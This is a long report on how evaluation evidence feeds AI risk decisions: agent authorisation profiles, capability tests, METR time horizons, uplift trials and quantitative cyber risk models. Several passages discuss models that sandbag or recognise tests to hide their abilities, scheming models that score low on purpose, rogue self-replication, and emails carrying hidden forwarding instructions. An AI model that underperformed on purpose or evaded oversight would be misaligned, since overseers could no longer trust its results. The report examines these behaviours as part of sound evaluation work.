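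Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those that many agents run on, have separate duties. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm). These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply.

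The Code's Safety and Security chapter makes model evaluation one part of risk analysis. After identifying a systemic risk, a company that signed the chapter gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, evaluates the model, works out how the harm could happen and estimates the risk. It then decides separately whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own safety policy, and proceeds only if it is.

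Signatories also use evaluations to check whether their mitigations work, including against deliberate attempts to defeat them. They are supposed to test a mitigation in more depth the more their acceptance decision depends on it. If a model would be too dangerous to release without a particular filter, they should test that filter very rigorously. But the evidence is mostly about a model and its provider's safeguards, so the law firm cannot use it to find out whether its own approvers read what they approve.

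### An authorisation record for agents

The World Economic Forum designed its May 2026 playbook for organisations adopting agents. The playbook's main tool is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a record of what an agent may do in one workflow. If the law firm used the same agent for email and for billing, it would need two profiles. Each profile contains the agent's scope, operating context, authority, controls, test evidence, monitoring records and approvals.

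The organisation builds the profile in three phases: design and assessment, preparation and deployment, and monitoring and improvement. It can't move to the next phase until it meets set criteria and the responsible people approve. In the design phase, the adopter defines the agent's role and limits, specifies the architecture and planned controls, and classifies the risk. The risk tier determines the level of assurance required, and therefore what evaluation evidence the agent needs before release.

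The tier also affects the promotion gates, the conditions for giving the agent more autonomy or authority. The Forum recommends starting with limited permissions and widening them only when new test evidence and experience in use support it. Someone also has to approve the change, even when the results are good.

The Forum gives no numbers for these gates, but the refund agent shows how much more evidence a higher limit can require. Suppose the retailer will tolerate an expected loss of $1,000 a month on its 10,000 requests. With the $50 limit, it can accept wrongful payments on 0.2% of requests, and about 1,500 test requests with no wrongful payment would support that rate at the 95% confidence level. With the $20,000 limit, the acceptable rate is 0.0005%, and the retailer would need about 600,000 requests with no wrongful payment, which is five years of refunds. It could not realistically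 pass that gate by testing the agent alone, so it would have to choose a lower limit or add the payment check and test the two together.

The 2025 white paper put evaluation before risk assessment so that test results could inform the risk estimate. In the playbook, the organisation first assigns a risk tier, then runs the main tests for that tier in a sandbox that resembles the real workplace. The two orders are compatible because an organisation needs some evidence to judge a risk and more to justify a release. But an adopter that follows only the playbook's order may assign the tier largely from the developer's documents. The Forum partly addresses this by having organisations reassess the tier after incidents, new tools or other important changes.

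Designing the controls before classifying the risk causes a less obvious problem. The Forum's reason for this order is sound, since an agent's tools, memory and approval steps all affect its risk. But approval steps are also mitigations. If the law firm counts its planned, untested approvals when it sets the tier, the tier may fall, and the firm will then need less evidence that the approvals work.

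The playbook doesn't specify whether the tier should reflect inherent or residual risk. Using inherent risk would avoid the problem, and so would adopting the approach of auditors or the EU Code. Auditors demand more evidence for a control when the inherent risk it addresses is higher, and the Code requires signatories to test a mitigation in more depth when more depends on it.

The playbook does follow the auditors in requiring two checks of controls. At the design stage, every limit on the agent's authority must have a technical means of enforcement. Before release, the controls must be in place and nobody should be able to bypass them in normal operation. Staff must also have tested that they can pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down. Preventing bypass only in normal operation is a weak standard when the risk is fraud, but the Forum also wants the sandbox tests to include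 simulated attacks.

Human approvers need testing too. The Forum warns that they may tire or start to trust the agent too much, and recommends regular exercises using cases with known answers. The law firm could add ten misaddressed drafts to the approval queue each month and count how many its approvers catch. Test results must also refer to a specific version of the system, so a firm that changes the underlying model can't simply reuse the old results.

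Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework follows a similar order, starting with assessing risks and limiting what agents can do, and placing testing among the later technical measures. The Forum notes that it also distinguishes between deployment settings, particularly where no single party controls identity, authorisation and oversight. A firm whose agent negotiates with another company's agent may be able to test only its own controls.

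### Who produces the evidence, and how good it is

These documents differ most in who has to do the work and whether anyone can compel them.

| Instrument | Who produces the evidence | Whether a risk needs control | Whether the controls work | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal security guides | Agencies and their assessors | Threats, weaknesses, harm and likelihood | Control assessment reports | Guidance for federal agencies, voluntary for others |
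| US audit standard | Company management and an auditor | Where the accounts could be materially wrong | Tests of design and operation | Compulsory in the audits it covers |
| NIST's AI framework | Any organisation that adopts it | Mapped impacts and risk tolerance | Measurements of controls and residual risk | Voluntary, under revision |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Analysis of intended use and foreseeable misuse | Tests against thresholds set in advance | Law, with a start date that depends on the amended timetable |
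| EU Code of Practice | Model providers that sign it | Risk analysis and an acceptance decision | Tests of mitigations, including under attack | Voluntary way to meet duties now in force |
| The Forum's profile | Adopters, with developers | Risk tier | Sandbox tests, sign-offs and monitoring | Voluntary |

A reader can learn from such documents which evidence should exist and whom to ask for it, but not whether the evidence is good. In its guide to risk assessment, NIST sets no particular level of formality, rigour or detail, and it cautions that assessments are often not precise instruments of measurement. An agency that spent an afternoon on its assessment and one that spent six months could therefore both correctly say that they had used the guide.

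Control assessments can also become a formality. NIST says that they are not about checklists or "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits", which suggests that some people treat them that way. Ziosi and colleagues likewise devote a category to implementation problems, where experts agree on what organisations should do but organisations still fall short.

The law firm could complete its profile and obtain every signature, and its approvers might still approve messages without reading them. Its file would show that somebody had accepted responsibility for the approval rule. A client who wanted to know whether the rule worked would learn more by using the auditors' strongest test and asking the firm to send its approvers a few misaddressed drafts without warning.

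## Capability tests and trials with people as evidence that mitigation is needed

In 2024, developers relied mainly on arguments from inability to suggest that their systems could not cause a catastrophe, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). They tested whether a model could do something dangerous, found that it could not, and concluded that it was safe in that respect. This argument is good when its premises are true, but the premises have become much harder to establish as models have improved.

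### The argument from inability

In its simplest form the argument has three premises:

1. Causing a particular harm with the model requires a particular ability.
2. Testers tried hard to draw that ability out of the model, and the model fell clearly short.
3. The model will stay short of it for as long as people use it.

If all of these are true, that harm needs no mitigation.

Suppose a developer worries that criminals with no technical skill could use its model to break into company networks. Its analysts decide that, for such an attack to work, the model would have to move from one computer to another inside a network by itself, so testers build a practice network and have the model try this. If the model never gets past the first computer, even with good tools and plenty of attempts, the developer doesn't need a filter for this kind of request.

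*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out a more demanding version. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A red team first works out how users, or the AI system itself, could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the system. The team then designs proxy tasks such that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The system must fail even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at the tasks, for example on demonstrations by people who can do them. Failing would support the conclusion that the model is too weak to be dangerous, even if anyone could download it and remove its restrictions.

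*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case that lists capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model has not crossed them. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper warns that a case built this way might not be sound even for near-future systems.

### How the premises fail

The first premise is false if there is an easier way to cause the harm than those the analysts considered. A criminal may not need a model that can move around a network if the model can write an email that persuades an employee to hand over a password. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the red team to be competitive with both real users and the AI system at finding harmful strategies. This requirement is hard for a small team to meet if millions of people will use the product.

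The second premise depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. A model can fail a test because it lacked a tool or reached its limit on text, and a determined user could soon fix either problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents, does this work. Its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose the software that connects it to its tools, and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run each of the main tasks six times. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough room to work and whether it passed any tasks by cheating. The process usually takes at least a week or two. A developer that puts less effort into elicitation will get lower scores, which gives it a reason to do less when a low score means avoiding an expensive safeguard.

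Refusals can also pass for inability. A model that declines to attack the practice network hasn't shown that it couldn't.

Tests can be easier or harder than real use. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it has found that agents do worse on messier work, so its results probably overstate what a model could do in an ordinary job. That error is on the safe side when the results are used to argue that a model is not capable enough to cause harm. A test that is harder than real use is more dangerous because it can understate what the model could do. For example, a model that gets stuck on a practice network might succeed if a moderately competent person helped it past the difficult steps.

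A model might also recognise a test and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They call deliberate failure sandbagging. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) raises the possibility that capable models limit their performance in tests, and describes monitors meant to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance.

Low scores on capability tests need the most scrutiny when the feared harm comes from the model itself. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* distinguishes the claim that a model is incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals of its own, from the claim that it couldn't do serious harm even if it schemed. Low scores on dangerous tasks are evidence for the second claim, but a scheming model would have a reason to score low on purpose, so the developer needs some independent reason to trust the scores. Fine-tuning the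 model on successful demonstrations may help, but this assumes that a model would find it harder to keep failing on purpose while its training rewards success.

The third premise can become false long after the tests, for example if someone connects the model to a specialised database or the developer trains it further. A wide margin between the model's ability and the dangerous level gives some protection against this, so it isn't enough for the model to fall just short of that level.

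If any premise fails, it follows only that the developer cannot rule out the harm. A criminal with a capable model still needs a target, time and a way to profit, and may lack all of them.

### Tests that models have outgrown

METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon. For most of its tasks, it pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then fits a curve for the chance that a model succeeds at a task of a given length:

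chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A five-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

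To estimate h well, testers need tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually passes. In November 2025 they still had them. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes, with a best estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors for two threats, automating AI research and "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself and operates outside anyone's control. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text, which is a reason for some caution.)

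A few months later the estimates had become far less useful. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the best models passed almost everything in the test suite. It had few very long tasks, and the human times for these were more often guesses than for shorter tasks.

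Suppose a developer had set the dangerous level at a horizon of 40 hours, a working week. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been clearly below it, because even the top of its range was under six hours. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 was also well below 40 hours, but its range extended past that, so the developer could not have ruled out that the model had reached the dangerous level. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

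In June, METR (2026) could not set an upper bound on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5. Before the model's release, METR ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a bound quickly, but the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had ever solved. METR would have needed more hard tasks that were ready to use.

METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model had occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, had made poor choices about what to measure and which information mattered. The results also fitted the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic supplied a little evidence that supported the same conclusion. The judgement seems reasonable, and METR acknowledged that a more confident one would require more time, tests and information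 from the developer. But the argument is much weaker than the one Clymer and colleagues describe, because it relies partly on a trend and partly on evidence from the company that wanted to release the model.

Trends are an unreliable substitute for a bound. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, but by early March Cotra thought that much too conservative. Equal proportional increases in time horizon are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. The reanalysis found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes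 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody yet has good data on whether difficulty also levels off among tasks that take weeks. If it does, a model's horizon could grow quickly across that range.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish (their time horizon) doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, if today's best model has a quarter of the dangerous horizon, its successors will reach the dangerous level in a little over seven months.

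The longer tasks are hard enough to measure some further improvement in models again, but most of the figures for how long people take to complete them are estimates. METR also added a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use, and staff scored the results. Staff found none good enough to use, although they rated the work of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Poor judgement is now one of the main remaining reasons to think that models can't run long research projects alone, and METR has only a handful of tasks that measure judgement.

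These results don't show that models can do in an office what they do in the tests. Faisal also reports a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam from the companies' internal data. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimated the time horizon on real work at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. This is one outsider's rough estimate, but it suggests that a model can do far better on a test than on the work the test is meant to represent.

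### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether a model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, though it had neither shown nor ruled out that the model was dangerous. These protections were part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it revised in 2026. The main worry was that someone might use a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

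Under the policy, Anthropic had to adopt stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which included training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added classifiers, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, and wider monitoring for attempts to get around them. It also included more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

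Anthropic had found that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company began preparing them anyway because it expected later models to be more likely to need them. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 but could not rule it out, and released the model with those protections in place. It did rule out the need for anything stronger for Opus 4, and it released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

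The activation is therefore not evidence that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic said it would keep testing the model and might remove or adjust the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. One reason it gave for acting early was to develop and refine the protections before it needed them.

A developer with the opposite rule, adding protections only after tests had shown the danger, could have seen the same results and added none. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Anthropic's classifiers use some extra computing power and occasionally block legitimate questions, whereas a missing safeguard might contribute to a great many deaths. If the harm would be 10,000 times as bad as the drawbacks of the protections, and the protections would reliably prevent it, they are worth having whenever the chance of the harm is above one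 in 10,000. Only an extraordinarily good test could justify an estimate below that.

The precautionary rule has weaknesses too. Anthropic itself decided how far below a threshold was far enough. And if testers can't rule out the danger for any new model, every new model gets the protections and the tests stop affecting the decision. It would then make more sense to spend the effort on finding out whether the protections work.

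### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Testing a model by itself cannot establish how much a person could achieve with its help. Uplift trials address this by comparing people who have an AI system with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in laboratory biology. The best models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, so those tests gave no evidence that the models lacked the relevant ability. But a novice may still be bad at laboratory work, even with excellent advice.

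Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to work without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial is better evidence of inherent risk than of the risk from products as companies sell them.

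The researchers decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The ratio between those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there was no difference.

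Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less trustworthy than a planned one, but it is the better guide to the size of the effect.

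The implications for risk depend on how large an increase would be too much. A tripling of novices' success is outside the interval, which is some reassurance for anyone who would act only on an increase that large. But 1.5 is close to the middle of the interval, so the result shouldn't reassure anyone who would act on a 50% increase. Either decision also depends on how many people would try and how bad success would be. And if a malicious group can choose its most able member, the average novice is the wrong person to worry about.

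The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some tasks, so even the people who finished could not necessarily have carried out a whole project. The trial may also have understated what AI can do. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

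The larger problem in December 2026 is the trial's age. Its newest models were about six months old when it appeared in February, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the trial cannot support an argument from inability for those models. Developers can run new trials, as Anthropic did on virology protocols for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers can also run the whole trial on computers, as in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where 57 novices answered biology questions or did coding tasks, but such a trial doesn't measure manual skill.

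### Agents that already have the ability

Most workplace agents are able to cause harm, so the argument from inability doesn't apply to them. The law firm's assistant can send a draft to the wrong person because it can send mail, which is what the firm bought it for. So the firm needs to know how often the assistant does something it shouldn't.

Researchers study how often agents commit serious violations by running them in simulated workplaces, where a wrong refund costs no one money. The airline simulation that Rabanser and colleagues used is too small to settle the question. Even a model with no serious violation in its 130 runs could have a true rate of up to 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. That bound assumes the runs were independent, but they included repeats of the same task, which are not.

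These tests also don't measure exposure, meaning how often risky situations arise in use, because nobody chose the tasks to match a particular company's requests. Suppose the law firm builds its own simulation with 100 situations chosen for their difficulty, such as two clients with the same surname, or an email with hidden instructions to forward a file. The assistant sends a document to the wrong person in 20 of them. Because the situations were chosen to be difficult, the firm can't apply that 20% failure rate to all its real messages. If one in 1,000 of its 2,000 monthly messages involves such a situation, it should expect about five misdirected documents a year. If an opponent starts sending it 50 hostile emails a month and the same failure rate holds, it should expect another ten every month.

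The firm would also have to grade the 20 failures by how much each would harm the client, and a benchmark designer who doesn't know the client can't do that.

The firm can still use the simulation to judge whether it needs a mitigation. The firm's limit was one misdirected document a year. Without a mitigation, it would stay within that limit only if the difficult situations came up in no more than about one message in 4,800, and it can check how often they do by going through last year's mail.

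## Risk models and expert estimates that turn test results into risk

The law firm can estimate how many documents will be misdirected each year by multiplying the 24,000 messages it sends by the fraction that are difficult (one in 1,000) and by the assistant's 20% failure rate on difficult messages in the simulation, which gives about five. This calculation is a small risk model, meaning an explicit account of the steps from an ability or a failure to a harm, with an estimate for each step where possible. Deliberate attacks usually need longer models, because an attacker has to get through several steps and can fail at any of them.

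### The general formula

expected harm = N × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ × S

N is the number of attempts in a year, and S is the severity, or average harm, of a successful attempt. P₁ is the chance of getting through the first step. Each later probability is conditional, so P₂ is the chance that someone who got through the first step also gets through the second. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that specialises in AI risk management, also splits N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes.

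Suppose 50 criminal groups each try to rob large companies four times a year. A group has to trick an employee with a tailored email (30% succeed), install working malware (25% of those succeed) and then steal data or money (40% of those succeed). Each successful attack does $2 million of damage. On average, six of the 200 attempts succeed, so the expected harm is $12 million a year. If help from an AI model raised the success rate of the malware step to 50%, the expected harm would double to $24 million.

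A capability test mainly informs the probabilities in the middle of the formula. The other terms need different evidence.

| Term | Main evidence | What a capability test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Police records, threat intelligence, past incidents | Little, though a capable model may let less skilled people try |
| Chance of passing each step | Past attacks, uplift trials, expert estimates | A good deal, if the test tasks resemble the step |
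| Chance that attackers can use the model's ability | Tests of the developer's safeguards | Nothing |
| Harm per success | Insurance claims, recovery costs, ransom payments | Little |

Attackers' access to the model's ability also matters when a developer chooses mitigations. Suppose the developer's safeguards deny the model's help to 60% of the groups. Those groups can still attack without AI, with their old 25% success rate at the malware step, so the expected harm falls from $24 million to $16.8 million. Even perfect safeguards could only bring it back to $12 million. A developer can't work out either figure from a capability score alone.

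### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, whereas a risk threshold directly sets how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

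Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

In the example, suppose society will tolerate $20 million of expected harm a year. Everything else being equal, the malware step can rise to about 42% before the harm reaches that limit, so the developer could set its capability threshold there. But if the number of criminal groups doubled, the expected harm would be $24 million even without AI, so the risk would exceed the limit even if the developer's model stayed below the threshold. The developer therefore needs to revise the threshold when conditions such as the number of attackers change, even if its model stays the same.

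Crossing a capability threshold need not lead straight to a new mitigation. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds as signs that a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. That inspection could take the form of a risk model.

In their April 2026 review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers still had little guidance on using test results in risk models. They describe risk modelling for the most advanced AI as at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries. They also point out that capability thresholds are poorly suited to harms that model performance doesn't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights.

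Their review also identifies a problem with marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. Developers use different baselines, including human performance, competitors' models and their own previous model. If each new model adds 20% to the risk from the one before, five releases will raise the risk to about two and a half times its original level, although no single release looks alarming. A limit on total risk would reveal the increase.

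### A pilot with five hacking puzzles

To use a test result in a risk model, someone has to judge how much it should change the estimated chance of a real step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts to do this for a malware step like the one in the example. The researchers chose five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The times for these five ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

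The researchers told the experts that a criminal group without AI would succeed at the malware step 25% of the time, an estimate from professional forecasters. For each puzzle, they then asked how likely the group would be to succeed with help from a language model that could solve that puzzle but no harder ones. The experts had seven and a half minutes to answer, five to discuss their answers in a group, and two and a half to revise them. This was a quick version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, consider each other's reasons and estimate again.

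The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread what was asked, so the results for the harder puzzles come from five people.

The experts estimated a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time, and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The second range is wide largely because the two discussion groups disagreed. On the fourth puzzle, the three people in one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the other group both gave 33%.

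The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second group thought real malware development was much messier than solving isolated puzzles, and that few criminals would know how to use a model well. In the earlier example, the first group's average would imply about $28 million of expected harm a year, and the second group's about $16 million.

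Discussion may have widened this gap, since the two groups talked separately. One member of the higher group raised their estimate from 40% to 55% after hearing from the others. Some participants also felt pushed to give a higher answer each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

Both groups saw the same information about the puzzles, so they disagreed about what success on a puzzle implies for real crime. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't help, and they recommend more direct evidence, such as uplift trials.

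### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds risk models for nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It first estimates each factor without AI, using incident data and expert review. It then estimates how each factor would change as AI models solved harder tasks on Cybench and on BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities.

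For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and level of AI ability, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Ten factors and five levels could require 50 sets of estimates per person, so the researchers skipped steps that attackers already passed at least 85% of the time. AI could raise the total by at most 18% at such a step, whereas it could quadruple the total at a step that only a quarter of attackers pass.

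The experts revised their answers after a workshop. The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to estimate a range for yearly damage.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about the probability of success at each step. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the difference may arise because a probability can't exceed 100%. But capability tests provide the least information about these quantities, so much of the disagreement would remain if only the tests improved.

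The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group average, as people should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. One expert gave a figure of about a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently ignoring that baseline.

Collecting estimates like these for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight the researchers prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts. They could compare its answers with human estimates only in the small-company ransomware scenario. There, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk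 than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

In seven of the nine scenarios, modelled expected harm was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025, and in the other two it was lower. Claude attributed the fall partly to AI tools getting in the way of skilled attackers. But Claude also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which reduced the weight of rare, very expensive attacks and so lowered the average. At least some of the apparent fall therefore came from the method of estimation.

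Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's abilities and did not model how defenders would respond, so the results are closer to inherent risk than to residual risk. The results for the "current" AI are also out of date, because developers have since released much stronger models.

### How seldom developers publish this step

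*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examines the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers, which are policies that explain how a company will identify and manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, all from SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two of them did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

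Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Meta's framework includes specific threat scenarios, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected company network, and lists abilities that would make them possible.

The 12 frameworks identified which abilities would trigger stronger safeguards, but none gave probability or severity scores for the risks they covered. All 12 also scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept.

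A developer can do comparatively well on risk modelling and still commit to few mitigations. xAI had the second-highest score for risk modelling but the lowest for risk treatment, at 5%.

A low score partly reflects a disagreement about what developers should publish, because SaferAI develops and advocates quantitative risk models and its staff helped to write the framework that the criteria come from. SaferAI had also helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework. The researchers scored written commitments and did not assess what companies do internally or whether the promised processes were any good. They used Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, and did not count other documents, such as the risk reports in which Anthropic rates its own risks. The study is therefore good evidence that developers rarely put this step in their frameworks,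 but weak evidence that they never carry it out.

### Objections to putting numbers on risk

A developer might reasonably hesitate to publish figures it could not defend. Multiplying several rough guesses can produce a figure that looks far more exact than it is. Suppose each of the three probabilities in the criminal example could be wrong by a factor of two, and the number of attempts and the damage could each be wrong by a factor of three. If all the errors went in the same direction, the $12 million estimate would be wrong by a factor of 72. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the estimate would more typically be wrong by a factor of about seven. Either way, the estimate is misleading without its range.

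Adding detail to a risk model can make this worse because each new step needs another estimate, even though a longer chain of steps may look more realistic. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that complex models were worthwhile when the data were so poor.

Success at one step may also be correlated with success at the others. A language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose attackers using a new model would have the same success rate at each of three steps, and that rate is equally likely to be 80% or 20%. The chance of passing all three steps is then the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. Multiplying the average rates for the three steps, each 50%, would give only 12.5%.

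The general formula gives the right answer if the estimates are conditional. An attacker who has passed the first step is more likely to have a strong helper, so the chance of passing the second is 68% rather than 50%. Experts may find it hard to make that adjustment in their heads. The nine-scenario study asked them to estimate each step assuming the previous one had succeeded, but Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. Modelling every relationship quickly becomes unmanageable, since five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

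The experts also have no track record of predicting the events that matter most. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but the AI catastrophes that these risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Even records of ordinary cybercrime often omit AI's role. Forecasters with good records on other subjects might help, but nobody has established that their skill carries over to these technical questions. Using language models as estimators raises another worry, because they are helping to assess the risks of systems like themselves.

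Rare events are hard to estimate, even for experts with good judgement. A one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that did $10 billion of damage would add $10 million to the expected harm, almost as much as the six ordinary attacks together, but an expert who pictures a typical attack could easily leave it out. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling such extremes separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. Risk models also cover only the scenarios someone has thought of, so their totals may be too low.

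### An unstated estimate is still an estimate

These are good reasons to distrust a particular number, but a developer still has to decide whether to adopt a mitigation. That decision involves a judgement about risk even if the developer never writes down a figure. Suppose a safeguard would cost $5 million a year and prevent half the damage from a certain kind of attack. A developer that rejects it because of the cost is acting as if the total damage were less than $10 million a year, or as if other people's losses mattered less than its own expenses.

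The same is true of capability thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) observes that capability evaluations can implicitly encode a tolerance for risk. If the developer states its estimate openly, critics can identify the assumption they disagree with. Murray and colleagues add in their methodology paper that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the modelers know to revise it, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to test.

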